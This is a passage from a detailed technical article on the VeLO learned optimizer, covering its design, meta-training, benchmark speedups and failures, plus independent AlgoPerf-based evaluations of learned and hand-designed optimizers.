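5. The mixing numbers combine a stored bank of tiny networks into a single tiny network for that tensor. It has two hidden layers of four units.
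6. The tiny network runs on every weight of the tensor and outputs a number d, which determines the weight's move.

The bank is part of θ, so meta-training finds it. Suppose one connection has a weight of 0.02 in one stored network and 0.04 in another, and the LSTM's mixing numbers for them are 0.5 and 1.5. The connection then gets 100 × (0.5 × 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.04) = 7, where 100 is a fixed scaling factor. Metz and colleagues give the final update to a weight in tensor p as:

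Δp = 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 c) · ‖p‖

Here ‖p‖ is the overall size of the tensor, so doubling all its weights doubles its moves. Raising c by 693 also doubles them. (The text mentions a second output of the tiny network, m, which does not appear in the formula.)

To tell the optimizer how far along the run is, the user enters the total number of steps T in advance. VeLO turns the current step t into nine numbers:

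tanh(10 (t/T − s)), one for each of nine values of s between 0.03 and 1.1

Each input rises smoothly from about −1 to about 1 as the run passes the fraction s. For s = 0.9, it is −0.9993 halfway through, 0 at 90% of the run and 0.76 at the end. With these inputs the LSTM can learn a schedule. When the team trained the same small models for various lengths between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end of each run. The user sets only T, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation of VeLO, also notes.

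The loss inputs compare averages over shorter and longer timescales. A value near −1 means the loss is falling, 0 means it is flat, and 1 means it is rising. In one experiment, the team trained an image classifier and gave VeLO the validation loss in these inputs instead of the training loss. When the model began to overfit, VeLO took smaller steps, and the model overfitted less. This surprised the team because meta-training had not involved validation loss.

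VeLO's step-size schedule was learned, not programmed. When VeLO trained a small Transformer, its step sizes rose quickly, fell quickly, rose slowly until near the end of training, and then fell again. A quick rise and a final decay are common in hand-designed schedules, but VeLO's developers had not seen the long slow rise before. Step sizes could also differ by a factor of up to a million between tensors, far more than with Adam or momentum.

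### Generating the practice tasks

Nobody had a collection of training tasks comparable to the existing text that language models learn from, so Metz and colleagues wrote a program that generates tasks at random.

| Kind of task | Models | Some of the random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, Vision Transformers | Images 4 to 64 pixels wide; fully connected networks with up to 4 hidden layers of 8 to 128 units |
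| Image reconstruction | Ordinary and variational autoencoders | Up to 4 hidden layers |
| Language modelling | Recurrent networks, Transformers | 8 to 256 recurrent units; 1 to 8 Transformer layers |
| Meta-training | Small learned optimizers | Practice runs of 1 to 100 steps |

The program also varied the dataset, the batch size, the scale of the starting weights and the activation function, which could be a sine or cosine.

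Next came task augmentation, which changes how a task trains without needing a new dataset. In one augmentation, the program multiplies the starting weights by a constant c and divides them by c again before the model uses them. The model computes the same outputs as before, but training goes differently. With c = 100, Adam still moves the stored weight by about 0.001, and the weight that the model actually uses moves by only 0.00001. This extends the rescaling trick of Lv and colleagues. Other augmentations made the gradients worse:

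- In 20% of tasks, the batch was smaller, and in another 20% (chosen independently) the model used 16-bit numbers.
- In 8% of tasks, the gradient came from evolution strategies, and in 8% from a limited number of random directions.
- In 5% of tasks, the gradient arrived between one and eight steps late, as it can when many computers train a model without waiting for each other.

Tasks' running times differed by up to four orders of magnitude, so a few slow tasks could have used most of the compute. To prevent this, the program first picked a time limit per training step, most often 20 microseconds and never more than 1,000, and then looked for a task that met it. Compiling a task to time it could take a couple of minutes, so the team timed about 10,000 tasks and trained a neural network to predict the running time from a task's description.

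This made meta-training feasible but skewed the practice tasks toward small models. Language models were eligible only when the time limit was at least 100 microseconds, which excluded them from about 60% of draws. The exact share is uncertain because the published probabilities for the four limits add up to 1.1. The largest fully connected classifier the program could generate had roughly half a million weights.

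### Four phases of meta-training

The meta-objective was the training loss at the end of each practice run, measured on extra batches. Run lengths were random, chosen on a logarithmic scale so that runs of 200 to 2,000 steps were as common as runs of 2,000 to 20,000. The team estimated the meta-gradient with ordinary evolution strategies, comparing complete runs in pairs. Both runs in a pair had the same starting weights and data, which made the comparison less noisy.

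Losses on different tasks have very different scales, so the team rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging. This prevents tasks with large losses from dominating, but meta-training then no longer minimizes a well-defined overall loss. Noise can even reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the gradient estimate for some meta-parameter is 10 one time in five and −1 otherwise. Its average is 1.2, but after rescaling the average is −0.6. Metz and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that the method worked well in practice, and better than rescaling the losses by hand.

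Between 1,000 and 4,000 chips ran the practice tasks for about four weeks. Each chip fetched the current θ, trained its models and sent an estimate back to a central machine, which updated θ with Adam. Estimates from slow tasks were often out of date on arrival. The central machine threw away any more than about ten updates old, so the larger tasks probably had even less influence than their share of the draws suggests.

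Practice runs cost more the longer they are, so the team started with short runs and small models. It changed the settings three times:

| Phase | Practice tasks | Tasks per update of θ | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about 17 days) | Smallest models, up to 20,000 steps | 131,072 | |
| 2 | Mid-sized models | 40,960 | Signs of overfitting to the practice tasks |
| 3 | As in phase 2, from an earlier checkpoint | 81,920 | Divergence on some evaluation tasks |
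| 4 | Larger models, up to 200,000 steps | Not stated | Poor results on long runs |

The researchers describe the process as ad hoc and hard to replicate. They had enough compute for only one run at full scale, so no experiment shows which of these choices mattered. *Celo*, a later paper on cheaper learned optimizers, argues that the compute required makes it impractical to improve optimizers like VeLO further.

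### The 83-task benchmark

The team's main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks, each of which can be trained on one chip in under an hour. The tasks belong to the same broad families as the meta-training tasks, but their settings were chosen by hand to resemble standard models. The team monitored some of these tasks during meta-training and changed the meta-training settings in response, so the test set was not completely held out.

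Each optimizer trained each model for 10,000 steps. Losses on different tasks are not comparable, so Metz and colleagues converted them into a speedup over Adam. They trained every task with Adam for 300,000 steps at a range of learning rates and recorded the lowest smoothed loss at each step. The speedup is the step at which this curve reaches VeLO's final loss, divided by 10,000. If Adam takes 40,000 steps, the speedup is 4. The speedup cannot exceed 30 because Adam's runs end at 300,000 steps.

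By this measure, VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks. It was more than 4 times faster on about half of them and more than 16 times faster on over 14%. A single run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 trials of NAdamW on more than 85% of the tasks. VeLO had its largest lead on a small image classifier with heavy dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Every optimizer except VeLO and the heavily tuned NAdamW failed on that task. VeLO's worst result relative to the other optimizers was on a recurrent language model with a large vocabulary, where it came second.

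When the loss has nearly levelled off, a small difference in loss can produce a large speedup. If Adam's loss after t steps is 1 + 1/√t, for example, it is 1.01 after 10,000 steps and 1.005 after 40,000. An optimizer that reaches 1.005 in 10,000 steps then has a speedup of 4, though its loss is only 0.5% lower than Adam's at that step. Such a speedup can still be valuable, but it is a poor measure of how much better the model is.

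The reference was also weak because Adam's learning rate stayed constant, whereas VeLO's steps shrink toward the end of the run. Much of VeLO's lead over Adam could therefore come from its learned schedule. The researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger reference that included Adam with two decaying schedules and RAdam, a variant of Adam. VeLO's median speedup fell from 3.25 to 2.18. This reference was still not ideal, because one of the two schedules only halves the learning rate in the first 10,000 steps. NAdamW is the most informative competitor because its tuned settings included a schedule.

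The median of 3.25 comes from tables in the paper's appendix, and it is lower than the "more than 4 times on about half" of the main result. The tables almost certainly cover a larger set of 109 tasks, which adds tasks such as training learned optimizers and training with evolution strategies. On this set, the speedups over tuned Adam look like this:

| Optimizer | Trials per task | 5th percentile | Median | Mean | Mean relative cost |
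|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1 | 0.03 | 3.25 | 7.10 | 1.02 |
| Adam, tuned learning rate | 14 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| OptList (a fixed list of settings for NAdamW) | 10 | 0.76 | 1.60 | 3.76 | 0.64 |
| NAdamW | 1,000 | 1.47 | 2.70 | 7.74 | 0.35 |

The last column averages the inverse of the speedup, so a task on which an optimizer is twice as fast counts as 0.5. This gives more weight to failures. VeLO's average is about the same as Adam's, even though VeLO is more than three times faster on a typical task. A small share of failures could explain this. If 8% of the tasks reached the team's cap of 10 on the inverse speedup, they would add 0.8 to the average, and the rest could average 0.25. VeLO is still the better choice for a single run on tasks like these, since every other optimizer had a higher average in a single untuned run. OptList has a lower average than VeLO when it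 is given ten trials, but the measure does not count the computation used for those trials.

The speedup is also measured in steps, but VeLO takes longer per step than Adam and needs about twice as much memory. (*PyLO*, a later software library, includes a faster GPU implementation of VeLO.) The speedup is based on training loss, not validation loss, and covers only runs of 10,000 steps, well within the range of run lengths used in meta-training.

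### Six larger workloads

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on six workloads from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes standard machine-learning benchmarks. These were a harder test because their models are much larger than the ones VeLO was meta-trained on. The team compared VeLO with 20 random trials of Adam, which used learning-rate warm-up and cosine decay. The organizers had already narrowed the search range for these trials to settings that work well.

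| Workload | VeLO's training loss against the 20 Adam trials | VeLO's validation result |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | Better than all | Much better |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Level with the best | Much worse |
| German–English translation | Better than all | Level |
| DeepSpeech, speech recognition | Better than all | Much better |
| Conformer, speech recognition | Level with the best | Level |
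| Graph network, properties of molecules | About the middle | Not discussed |

VeLO's speech and translation results are good evidence that it can work beyond its meta-training tasks, none of which involved speech or translation. Its weakest result was on the graph network, and the team points out that meta-training included neither graph networks nor scientific data. On ResNet-50, VeLO fitted the training data as well as the best Adam trial but overfitted severely, a predictable risk when the meta-objective is training loss alone.

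Twenty trials is a small search. In another experiment, the researchers gave Adam 100 trials over a wider range of settings, and it overtook VeLO on translation. The same experiment used larger batches. With batches 8 times larger, VeLO was ahead on every workload except the graph network. With batches 32 times larger, both optimizers did badly, and each was ahead on three workloads.

VeLO also did well on several other kinds of training not included in its meta-training. It beat the published baseline for distilling a large image classifier into a smaller one and reached a lower training loss than the standard optimizer on object detection. It matched a tuned Adam on a 200-million-parameter Transformer that plays 46 Atari games, and a tuned Adafactor (a relative of Adam that stores the squared-gradient averages in compressed form) on a 300-million-parameter language model.

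### Models beyond the practice range

The team estimates that VeLO works well on 90 to 95% of the tasks they tried, and the paper describes many of the failures. It counts any result clearly worse than a tuned baseline as a failure, which is a strict standard for an untuned optimizer.

VeLO fell behind as models approached and passed about 500 million parameters. Few of its meta-training tasks used models with even 25 million parameters, 5% of that size. The trend was clearest in Vision Transformers trained on 900 million images. VeLO matched or beat Adam on all the base-size models, but it began to fall behind on ViT-L, with about 300 million parameters, and was clearly behind on ViT-H, with 650 million. Adam was a strong baseline because researchers had spent more than a year tuning its settings and schedule for these models.

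VeLO had more serious problems with language models. Its first runs on a Transformer with 100 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of web text often diverged. The team traced this to the weights, which kept growing until the activations became too large for the computer's number format. The meta-training tasks were much smaller and probably did little to train VeLO to keep weights from growing that far. The update formula may have made the growth worse, since it produces larger updates for larger weights, but the team did not test this.

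The researchers stabilized the runs with weight decay, adding a penalty on large weights to the loss, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁶. Unlike the decoupled weight decay in AdamW, this penalty reached VeLO through the gradients. With small batches, VeLO then beat an Adafactor baseline with a tuned learning rate. However, VeLO was supposed to have no settings, and somebody has to choose this coefficient.

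With very large batches, VeLO fell behind Adafactor on the same model, which contradicts what the team had found for small models. If the number of training examples stays fixed, larger batches mean fewer steps, and beyond a critical batch size the final loss gets worse. For two small Transformers, VeLO's critical batch size was about ten times larger than that of tuned Adam, SGD or momentum, but this advantage had disappeared by 100 million parameters.

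The largest test was training a language model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. Only a few of VeLO's meta-training tasks had used a model even about 1/320 as large. VeLO was unstable even with weight decay. After the same number of steps, it also had a higher loss than untuned Adafactor, even though its batch size was four times as large and it had therefore processed four times as many tokens.

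Model size may not fully explain VeLO's results on the language models. The software for these experiments forced VeLO to treat every layer separately, so the layers could not exchange information in step 3. VeLO had not been meta-trained under this restriction. But the 300-million-parameter model had the same restriction, and VeLO did as well as Adafactor there.

In another experiment, the team gradually widened three kinds of small model and trained each version for 10,000 steps. On Transformers, VeLO kept a roughly constant lead over tuned Adam, and a 10-million-parameter model trained with VeLO reached a lower loss than a 100-million-parameter model trained with Adam. On an autoencoder and an image classifier, VeLO's lead shrank with width until Adam matched or beat it. The size at which VeLO loses its advantage therefore depends on the kind of model, and a single threshold of 500 million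 parameters is only a rough guide.

If VeLO's practice tasks limit its performance, meta-training it on tasks closer to the target should help. The researchers tested this on a small scale by continuing to meta-train VeLO on one five-layer Transformer, using 16 chips for about five days. Its speedup over Adam rose from 3.2 times to 4.2 times. Results on a similar Transformer four times as wide also improved by about 10%, which suggests that some of the benefit carries over to larger models. A large gap in size does not necessarily make other learned optimizers fail. Moudgil and colleagues report stable training of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times larger than their practice tasks.

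### Runs near and beyond 200,000 steps

Before phase 4, the last phase of meta-training, no practice run was longer than 20,000 steps. When the team tried the pre-phase-4 version of VeLO on runs of up to 100,000 steps, it did well on some tasks, but on others the loss became erratic. One fix was to add up the gradients of ten steps and apply VeLO once, so that it made only 10,000 updates in a run of 100,000 steps. The other was to continue meta-training with longer runs, as the team did in phase 4. That removed the instability on one image classifier and greatly improved the results on two small Transformers.

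Longer practice runs extended the training length at which VeLO worked well, but a limit remained. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO's performance relative to hand-designed optimizers declines as runs approach 200,000 steps and keeps declining beyond that. The most extreme example was a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals. After 46,000 steps, VeLO had a lower training loss than a tuned Adam had after 184,000, and it remained far ahead up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, VeLO did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs.

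Very long runs were rare even in phase 4, which may explain why VeLO had trouble with run lengths included in its meta-training. If the lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 200 to 200,000 steps, a third of the runs exceeded 20,000 steps, and only about 4% exceeded 150,000. Because of the time limits, most of these longest runs were also on tiny models. The released code includes an optional safeguard that accumulates gradients when the user requests more than 150,000 steps.

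This limit also affected some of the successes. In the longer distillation runs, the team increased the batch size to about 65,000 images to keep the number of steps within VeLO's range. That works as long as the model can make good use of large batches, which the 100-million-parameter language model could not.

### Continuing a finished run

People often continue training a model past the planned end, either on more of the same data or on new data for a specific task. Hand-designed optimizers can usually do this with a new learning rate. VeLO has more difficulty because every run in its meta-training started from random weights and stopped at its planned final step.

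The time inputs show what goes wrong. In meta-training, the switch for s = 1.1 never went above tanh(−1), or −0.76. If a user continues a run of 8,000 steps to 20,000 without changing T, t/T reaches 2.5 and the switch is at 1, a value that the LSTM never received in practice. The team tried four ways of continuing a run, all with the model's trained weights:

- Carry on with the old memory and the old T.
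- Erase the optimizer's memory and start it again, with T set to the length of the continuation.
- Keep the memory, but set the step counter to zero and T to the length of the continuation.
- Keep the memory and the counter, but increase T to the combined length of both runs.

They compared the four on 620 tasks with 20,000 steps in total, split at a random point that was on average halfway. Continuing with the old T gave the worst final loss in 52% of the tasks, and the loss tended to drift slowly upward. Erasing the memory was the next worst, and it often made the loss jump sharply and then partly recover. Increasing T was the best in 49% of the tasks.

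The researchers also trained each model in a single run of 20,000 steps. This beat increasing T in only 54% of the tasks, so a user who picks the right method loses little on runs of this length. The failure is serious mainly for users who do not know which method to pick.

Taking over a model from another optimizer is harder, since there is no VeLO memory to keep. The team trained a small image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then with VeLO for 12,000. The loss jumped at the switch and eventually fell below what Adam would have reached, but training with VeLO from random weights for only the 12,000 steps would have given a better result. Practice runs that start from partly trained models would be the obvious remedy. In *Narrowing the Focus*, Kristiansen, Sandler and colleagues (2024) observed that learned optimizers had been generally unsuccessful as a method for every problem,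 and turned to learned optimizers specifically for pretrained models.

### Reinforcement learning

VeLO's practice tasks did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. Metz and colleagues tested it on Ant, a standard simulation in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. With PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, VeLO trained a policy that could walk but received considerably less reward than one trained by Adam with default settings. When the gradients came from evolution strategies, the robot stood still and never learned to walk.

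The robot task differed from VeLO's practice tasks mainly in how its data arose. In the practice tasks, the data stayed the same however the model behaved, whereas a robot that stands still collects only data about standing still. The optimizer then has to push the policy out of a state in which the gradient carries almost no information about walking, and none of the practice tasks required that. Model size cannot explain VeLO's trouble with the robot, because the network that controlled it had four layers of 32 units, well within the practice range. Gradients from evolution strategies were not entirely new either, since 8% of the practice tasks used them. The team also had trouble when it used VeLO to meta-train other learned optimizers, although the practice set included that kind of task.

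## Independent tests of VeLO and open optimizer competitions

The comparisons that favored VeLO came from the team that built it. Fady Rezk and three colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, who had no part in building it, ran their own in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*. They took four workloads from AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms that MLCommons maintains:

- Criteo, where a recommendation model predicts which advertisements people will click.
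- FastMRI, where a U-Net (a kind of convolutional network) reconstructs MRI scans.
- ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 classifies photographs.
- OGBG, where a graph network predicts properties of molecules.

The team compared VeLO with Adam, NAdam, NAdamW, and SGD with heavy-ball or Nesterov momentum. It used one fixed setting for each of these optimizers, without tuning. The three Adam variants had a warm-up followed by cosine decay, but the published settings list no schedule for the two versions of SGD. The team measured the loss after a fixed budget and how long each optimizer took to reach a target.

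### Time to target

To set the target for a workload, the team ran the optimizers for the full time limit and took their results at the 75% mark. The best median result over several trials became the target. An optimizer that did not reach the target within the limit got an infinite time.

A performance profile combines these times across workloads:

r = the optimizer's time / the fastest optimizer's time on the same workload

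ρ(τ) = the share of workloads on which r is at most τ

score = the area under ρ from τ = 1 to a cut-off, divided by (cut-off − 1)

An optimizer that is fastest on every workload scores 1. Here is a made-up race between three optimizers on two workloads, with a cut-off of 4:

| Optimizer | Workload 1 | Workload 2 | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 min | 240 min | 1 and 2 | 0.83 |
| Q | 150 min | 120 min | 1.5 and 1 | 0.92 |
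| R | 200 min | Never | 2 and ∞ | 0.33 |

P's profile is 0.5 between τ = 1 and τ = 2, because P is within a factor of τ of the fastest time on only one of the two workloads. From τ = 2 to τ = 4 it is 1. The area under the profile is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and dividing by 3 gives 0.83. Equivalently, the score is the average of (4 − r)/3 over the workloads, where r is P's time divided by the fastest time and a workload counts as zero if r is above 4.

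R loses half of its possible score by missing a single target, however narrowly. The scores also depend on the other entries. Without Q, P would be the fastest on both workloads, and its score would rise to 1 with no change in its times.

### VeLO against five untuned optimizers

These are the median times to target in seconds. VeLO appears twice because the team ran it with two declared run lengths.

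| Target | VeLO, full length | VeLO, 75% length | Adam | NAdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo, training | Never | 6,088 | 3,746 | 6,232 |
| FastMRI, training | Never | Never | 5,817 | Never |
| ImageNet, training | Never | Never | 48,341 | 70,831 |
| OGBG, training | 13,215 | Never | 9,277 | Never |
| Criteo, validation | Never | Never | 7,644 | 6,939 |
| FastMRI, validation | 5,728 | 5,913 | Never | Never |
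| ImageNet, validation | 62,587 | 58,713 | Never | 63,502 |
| OGBG, validation | 8,779 | 7,238 | Never | Never |

NAdam reached only the training target on Criteo, and the two versions of SGD reached no target at all.

Adam was the only optimizer to reach all four training targets, and was the fastest each time. VeLO with the full training length reached one of them, taking 42% longer than Adam. The training scores were 1.00 for Adam, 0.36 for NAdamW, 0.24 for NAdam and 0.19 for VeLO. This is the most damaging result for VeLO, since it was meta-trained only to achieve low training loss.

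Rezk's team timed VeLO for a small part of each run to estimate how many steps would fit into the time limit, then set its declared run length to either that number or 75% of it. A shorter declared length pushes VeLO to converge sooner, but the result may be worse. Only the 75% setting reached the training target on Criteo, and only the full-length setting did on OGBG. Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO has a critical setting that needs tuning for each problem.

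The evidence for that conclusion is stronger on OGBG than on Criteo. On OGBG, the full-length run ended with a training precision of 76.6%, while the 75% run ended at 72.6%, well short of the 75.9% target. On Criteo, the 75% run ended with an average loss of 0.1236, above the target of 0.12215, so its loss must have reached the target earlier and then risen again. The full-length run never reached the target but ended slightly lower, at 0.1232. When the team limited steps instead of time, with a slightly easier target, both versions reached it.

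Like VeLO, Adam with cosine decay needs a declared run length, and the team set Adam's to 75% of the benchmark's suggested number of steps. VeLO still has fewer settings than Adam, which also needs a learning rate, but the run length matters more to VeLO than the phrase "hyperparameter-free" implies.

The second measure was the loss after a fixed number of steps:

| Workload | VeLO, training | Best rival, training | VeLO, validation | Best rival, validation |
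|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1229 | 0.1220 (NAdamW) | 0.1240 | 0.1237 (Adam, NAdamW) |
| FastMRI | 0.2804 | 0.2692 (NAdam) | 0.2851 | 0.2850 (Adam) |
| ImageNet | 0.1046 | 0.0470 (Adam, NAdamW) | 1.5017 | 1.6345 (NAdamW) |
| OGBG | 0.0153 | 0.0165 (Adam) | 0.0522 | 0.0462 (Nesterov) |

VeLO had the lowest loss in two of the eight comparisons. Adam alone had a lower loss than VeLO in the other six, so the result isn't just due to the hard standard of beating all five rivals. On FastMRI validation, though, the gap between Adam and VeLO was within the noise. A lower loss also didn't guarantee better precision: on OGBG, Nesterov had the lowest validation loss but the second-worst validation precision, 23.0% against 27.6% for VeLO.

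### VeLO's wins on validation

VeLO had much better time-to-target results on validation data. It reached three of the four targets, and no rival reached the FastMRI or OGBG target. It scored 0.71, or 0.74 with the shorter length, against 0.49 for NAdamW and 0.24 for Adam.

Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO did well here because it trained less effectively. Models overfit on several of the workloads, so an optimizer that fits the training data less closely can do better on new examples. VeLO also takes longer per step, so it completes fewer steps in the same time, which has much the same effect as stopping early. On Criteo it took 1.48 seconds per step against 1.07 for NAdamW, and on ImageNet it was about 18% slower than heavy-ball SGD. But slower steps can't be the whole explanation, because VeLO was about as fast as SGD on FastMRI and OGBG.

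When the team limited steps instead of time, full-length VeLO was the only optimizer to reach all four validation targets, yet it scored 0.39 against 0.50 for Adam, which reached only two. The reason seems to be the cut-off for how much slower than the fastest optimizer a result can be and still count. Most of the published scores fit a cut-off of about 3 times the fastest result for time but only about 1.5 times for steps. With a cut-off of 3 for both, VeLO's step score would be 0.85 and Adam's would stay at 0.50. The training scores have the same problem. VeLO took about 1.5 times as many steps as Adam to reach two training targets, which put it just outside the cut-off, so it scored 0.00.

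Some of these wins were also narrow. The FastMRI target was a similarity of 72.671% between the reconstructed and the true scan. Adam never reached it, ending at 72.614%, so its time was recorded as infinite. VeLO reached the target but then fell slightly below it, ending at 72.666%.

On ImageNet, VeLO beat weak baselines, with a validation accuracy of 72.9% against 71.4% for NAdamW and 69.9% for Adam, which had no weight decay to limit overfitting. A tuned entry in the same tables reached 77.5%. This agrees with Metz and colleagues' finding that VeLO overfitted much more than a tuned Adam on the same model.

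### Differences from the makers' protocol

Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on only four workloads, so the choice of workloads matters. They picked ones as close as possible to VeLO's meta-training tasks. They reasoned that meta-training had included many ResNets and autoencoders, and that the graph network and the recommendation model consist largely of fully connected layers, which it had also included. Metz and colleagues, by contrast, attributed VeLO's poor result on the graph network partly to the lack of graph networks in meta-training. Rezk and colleagues also left out the Vision Transformer, translation and DeepSpeech, the three workloads on which VeLO had beaten all 20 Adam trials in its makers' tests. Only ResNet-50 and the graph network appear in both studies, and VeLO did better on the graph network in Rezk and colleagues' tests than in its makers' tests.

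The ImageNet run, at about 157,000 steps, was also close to the longest that VeLO handles well. Metz and colleagues had already reported that VeLO's performance relative to other optimizers declines as runs approach 200,000 steps.

Leaving the rival optimizers untuned strengthens the result on training loss, since tuning could only have increased Adam's lead, but it weakens VeLO's validation wins, because nobody would train ResNet-50 for real use with those settings. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam, ran everything for a fixed number of steps, and published their results mostly as training curves. They did not release the code for that evaluation, so the Edinburgh team could not rerun it to find where the two studies diverged.

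The study gives good reason to doubt that VeLO trains faster than Adam on medium-sized models. An untuned VeLO was still a reasonable choice for someone who cared about validation results and could do only one training run.

### The AlgoPerf competition

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf to address stalled progress, which it attributed to the lack of a convincing way to compare training algorithms. MLCommons then opened the benchmark to outside entrants. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) analysed the roughly 4,000 training runs from the first competition.

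Entrants could change the update rule, the optimizer's memory, the selection of data and the batch size, but not the model or the loss. The same rule had to work on all eight workloads without special instructions for any of them. The eight were Rezk's four plus a Vision Transformer, two speech recognizers and a translation model. After the entries were in, the organizers chose six altered versions to run as well, such as a FastMRI model with a different activation function. An entry that failed on an altered version lost its score on the original. All runs used the same type of machine, with eight V100 GPUs.

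Entrants could choose between two sets of rules, which differ in how they treat tuning:

| | External tuning | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Five trials per workload, drawn from a range or list that the entrant supplies | One run; any tuning happens inside it |
| Time that counts | The fastest of the five trials | The whole run |
| Time limit | About 2 to 21.5 hours, depending on the workload | Three times as long |
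| Situation it imitates | A team that can run five trials side by side | One machine and no trials |

The organizers ran everything five times with different random seeds and used the median, so an entry had to reach the target in at least three runs to get a finite time. The cut-off for the score was 4.

Distributed Shampoo, Meta engineers' version of the hand-designed Shampoo optimizer, won under external tuning. It scored 0.78, against 0.57 for the organizers' baseline, NAdamW with warm-up and cosine decay, and trained about 28% faster on average. It was the fastest on only two of the eight workloads, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry, but it won because it reached the target on seven workloads at competitive speed. A tuned Schedule-Free AdamW came second with 0.71.

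Self-tuning was much harder:

| Self-tuning entry | Score | Average time relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Baseline (NAdamW, one setting) | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| NAdamW with three settings in turn | 0.33 | 1.92 |
| Sinv6 75 (learned) | 0.14 | 2.58 |
| Sinv6 (learned) | 0.09 | 2.69 |
| AdamG | 0.00 | 3.94 |

The averages count a failed run as if it had reached the target at the time limit, so they overstate the performance of entries that failed often. Schedule-Free AdamW, which replaces the decaying learning rate with an average of the weights over the run, was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8%. MLCommons paid no prize because the rules required a second, unaffiliated entry to beat the baseline as well.

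Hand-designed optimizers have made progress toward working without tuning. Schedule-Free AdamW, the self-tuning winner, was about 10% faster in a single run than the external-tuning baseline was with five trials, on the seven workloads that both could train. Distributed Shampoo, also with five trials, was about 24% faster than Schedule-Free AdamW on the workloads that both trained.

### Two learned optimizers in the competition

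Sinv6 and Sinv6 75 were neural learned optimizers that Abhinav Moudgil, later the first author of *Celo2*, had meta-trained on small tasks. Sinv6 75 differs from Sinv6 in declaring 75% of the expected steps, as Rezk's team did with VeLO. The organizers scored 15 entries, none of which was VeLO.

Both learned optimizers missed the targets on ResNet-50, the Vision Transformer and the Conformer speech recognizer, even with three times the normal time limit. No self-tuning entry reached the ResNet-50 target, and only one entry did so reliably under external tuning. On Criteo, both learned optimizers stopped with an error before the first evaluation, which can happen when a program runs out of memory. On OGBG, they reached the target but took more than four times as long as the fastest entry, which also counts as a failure.

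On the three remaining workloads, Sinv6 75 took 3.0 times as long as the fastest entry (FastMRI), 3.4 times as long (DeepSpeech) and 2.2 times as long (translation). These results contribute 0.33, 0.20 and 0.61, and dividing their sum by eight gives the score of 0.14. The shorter declared length helped on all three workloads but slowed the optimizer on OGBG, so Sinv6 75 showed the same sensitivity that Rezk's team found in VeLO, a different learned optimizer.

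The self-tuning rules should have suited learned optimizers, whose main promise is good training without tuning trials, and the measured time excludes meta-training. It also excludes the organizers' one-off search for a single NAdamW setting to use as the baseline under these rules, though that search was far simpler than meta-training. The comparison suggests that one well-chosen setting of a hand-designed optimizer could beat a small learned optimizer across varied tasks in 2024. It provides little evidence about how a learned optimizer with VeLO's meta-training would have ranked, and some of the targets in Rezk's tests were lower than the competition's. For ImageNet, Rezk's validation target was 71.0% accuracy, whereas the competition's was 77.4%, which VeLO did not approach.

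Implementation affects the results when optimizers are compared by training time. Before the organizers improved the PyTorch versions of the workloads, the speed gap between the two software frameworks in use, PyTorch and JAX, could be as large as 60%, more than twice the winner's advantage. A faster LSTM routine halved the time on DeepSpeech. A learned optimizer written as research code could also be slowed somewhat by its implementation. But Sinv6 missed targets even with a tripled time limit, which slow code alone cannot explain.

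### Results up to 2026

Schedule-Free AdamW has stayed ahead of other methods that aim to remove tuning. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) found that it beat Mechanic and Prodigy, which set their own learning rates, by a large margin in AlgoPerf score. The margin is approximate because the comparison reused running times from the competition instead of measuring all methods on the same hardware.

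In October 2026, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* reported a new round with 13 self-tuning entries. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first again, and the runner-up was an entry whose settings made it effectively AdamW, so hand-designed rules took the top two places. The 2024 competition had no decoder-only language model, the type used in chatbots, but the new version of the benchmark includes one.

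AlgoPerf is good evidence about small and medium models because it covers varied tasks, measures wall-clock time and accounts for tuning. Its ranking also seems fairly stable, since the order of the self-tuning entries never changed when Kasimbeg's team removed the workloads one at a time. But scoring one self-tuning entry took about 1,850 hours (77 days) on an eight-GPU machine, which limits how often anyone can run such a test and how large its models can be.

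Several features of the benchmark make it a poor guide to the largest runs. Its models train in less than a day on eight GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, whereas a large language model trains for weeks on thousands of chips. An entry gets no credit for improving after it reaches the target, but a company with a fixed amount of compute wants the lowest loss it can reach. Kasimbeg and colleagues also note that entrants can learn a good deal from the time limits and targets about how long to train and what error to expect. Someone training a new kind of model lacks this information, which matters for an optimizer that needs the run length in advance.

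The nanoGPT speedrun is an open contest closer to language-model practice. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes it as a race to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants may change the model as well as the optimizer, so a new record does not by itself show that the optimizer is better. The model is also small, as in the earlier tests.

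Moudgil and colleagues reported that VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. For models with billions of parameters, the direct evidence is still a run by VeLO's developers, in which training an 8-billion-parameter model was unstable.

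## Learned optimizers trained cheaply on small tasks

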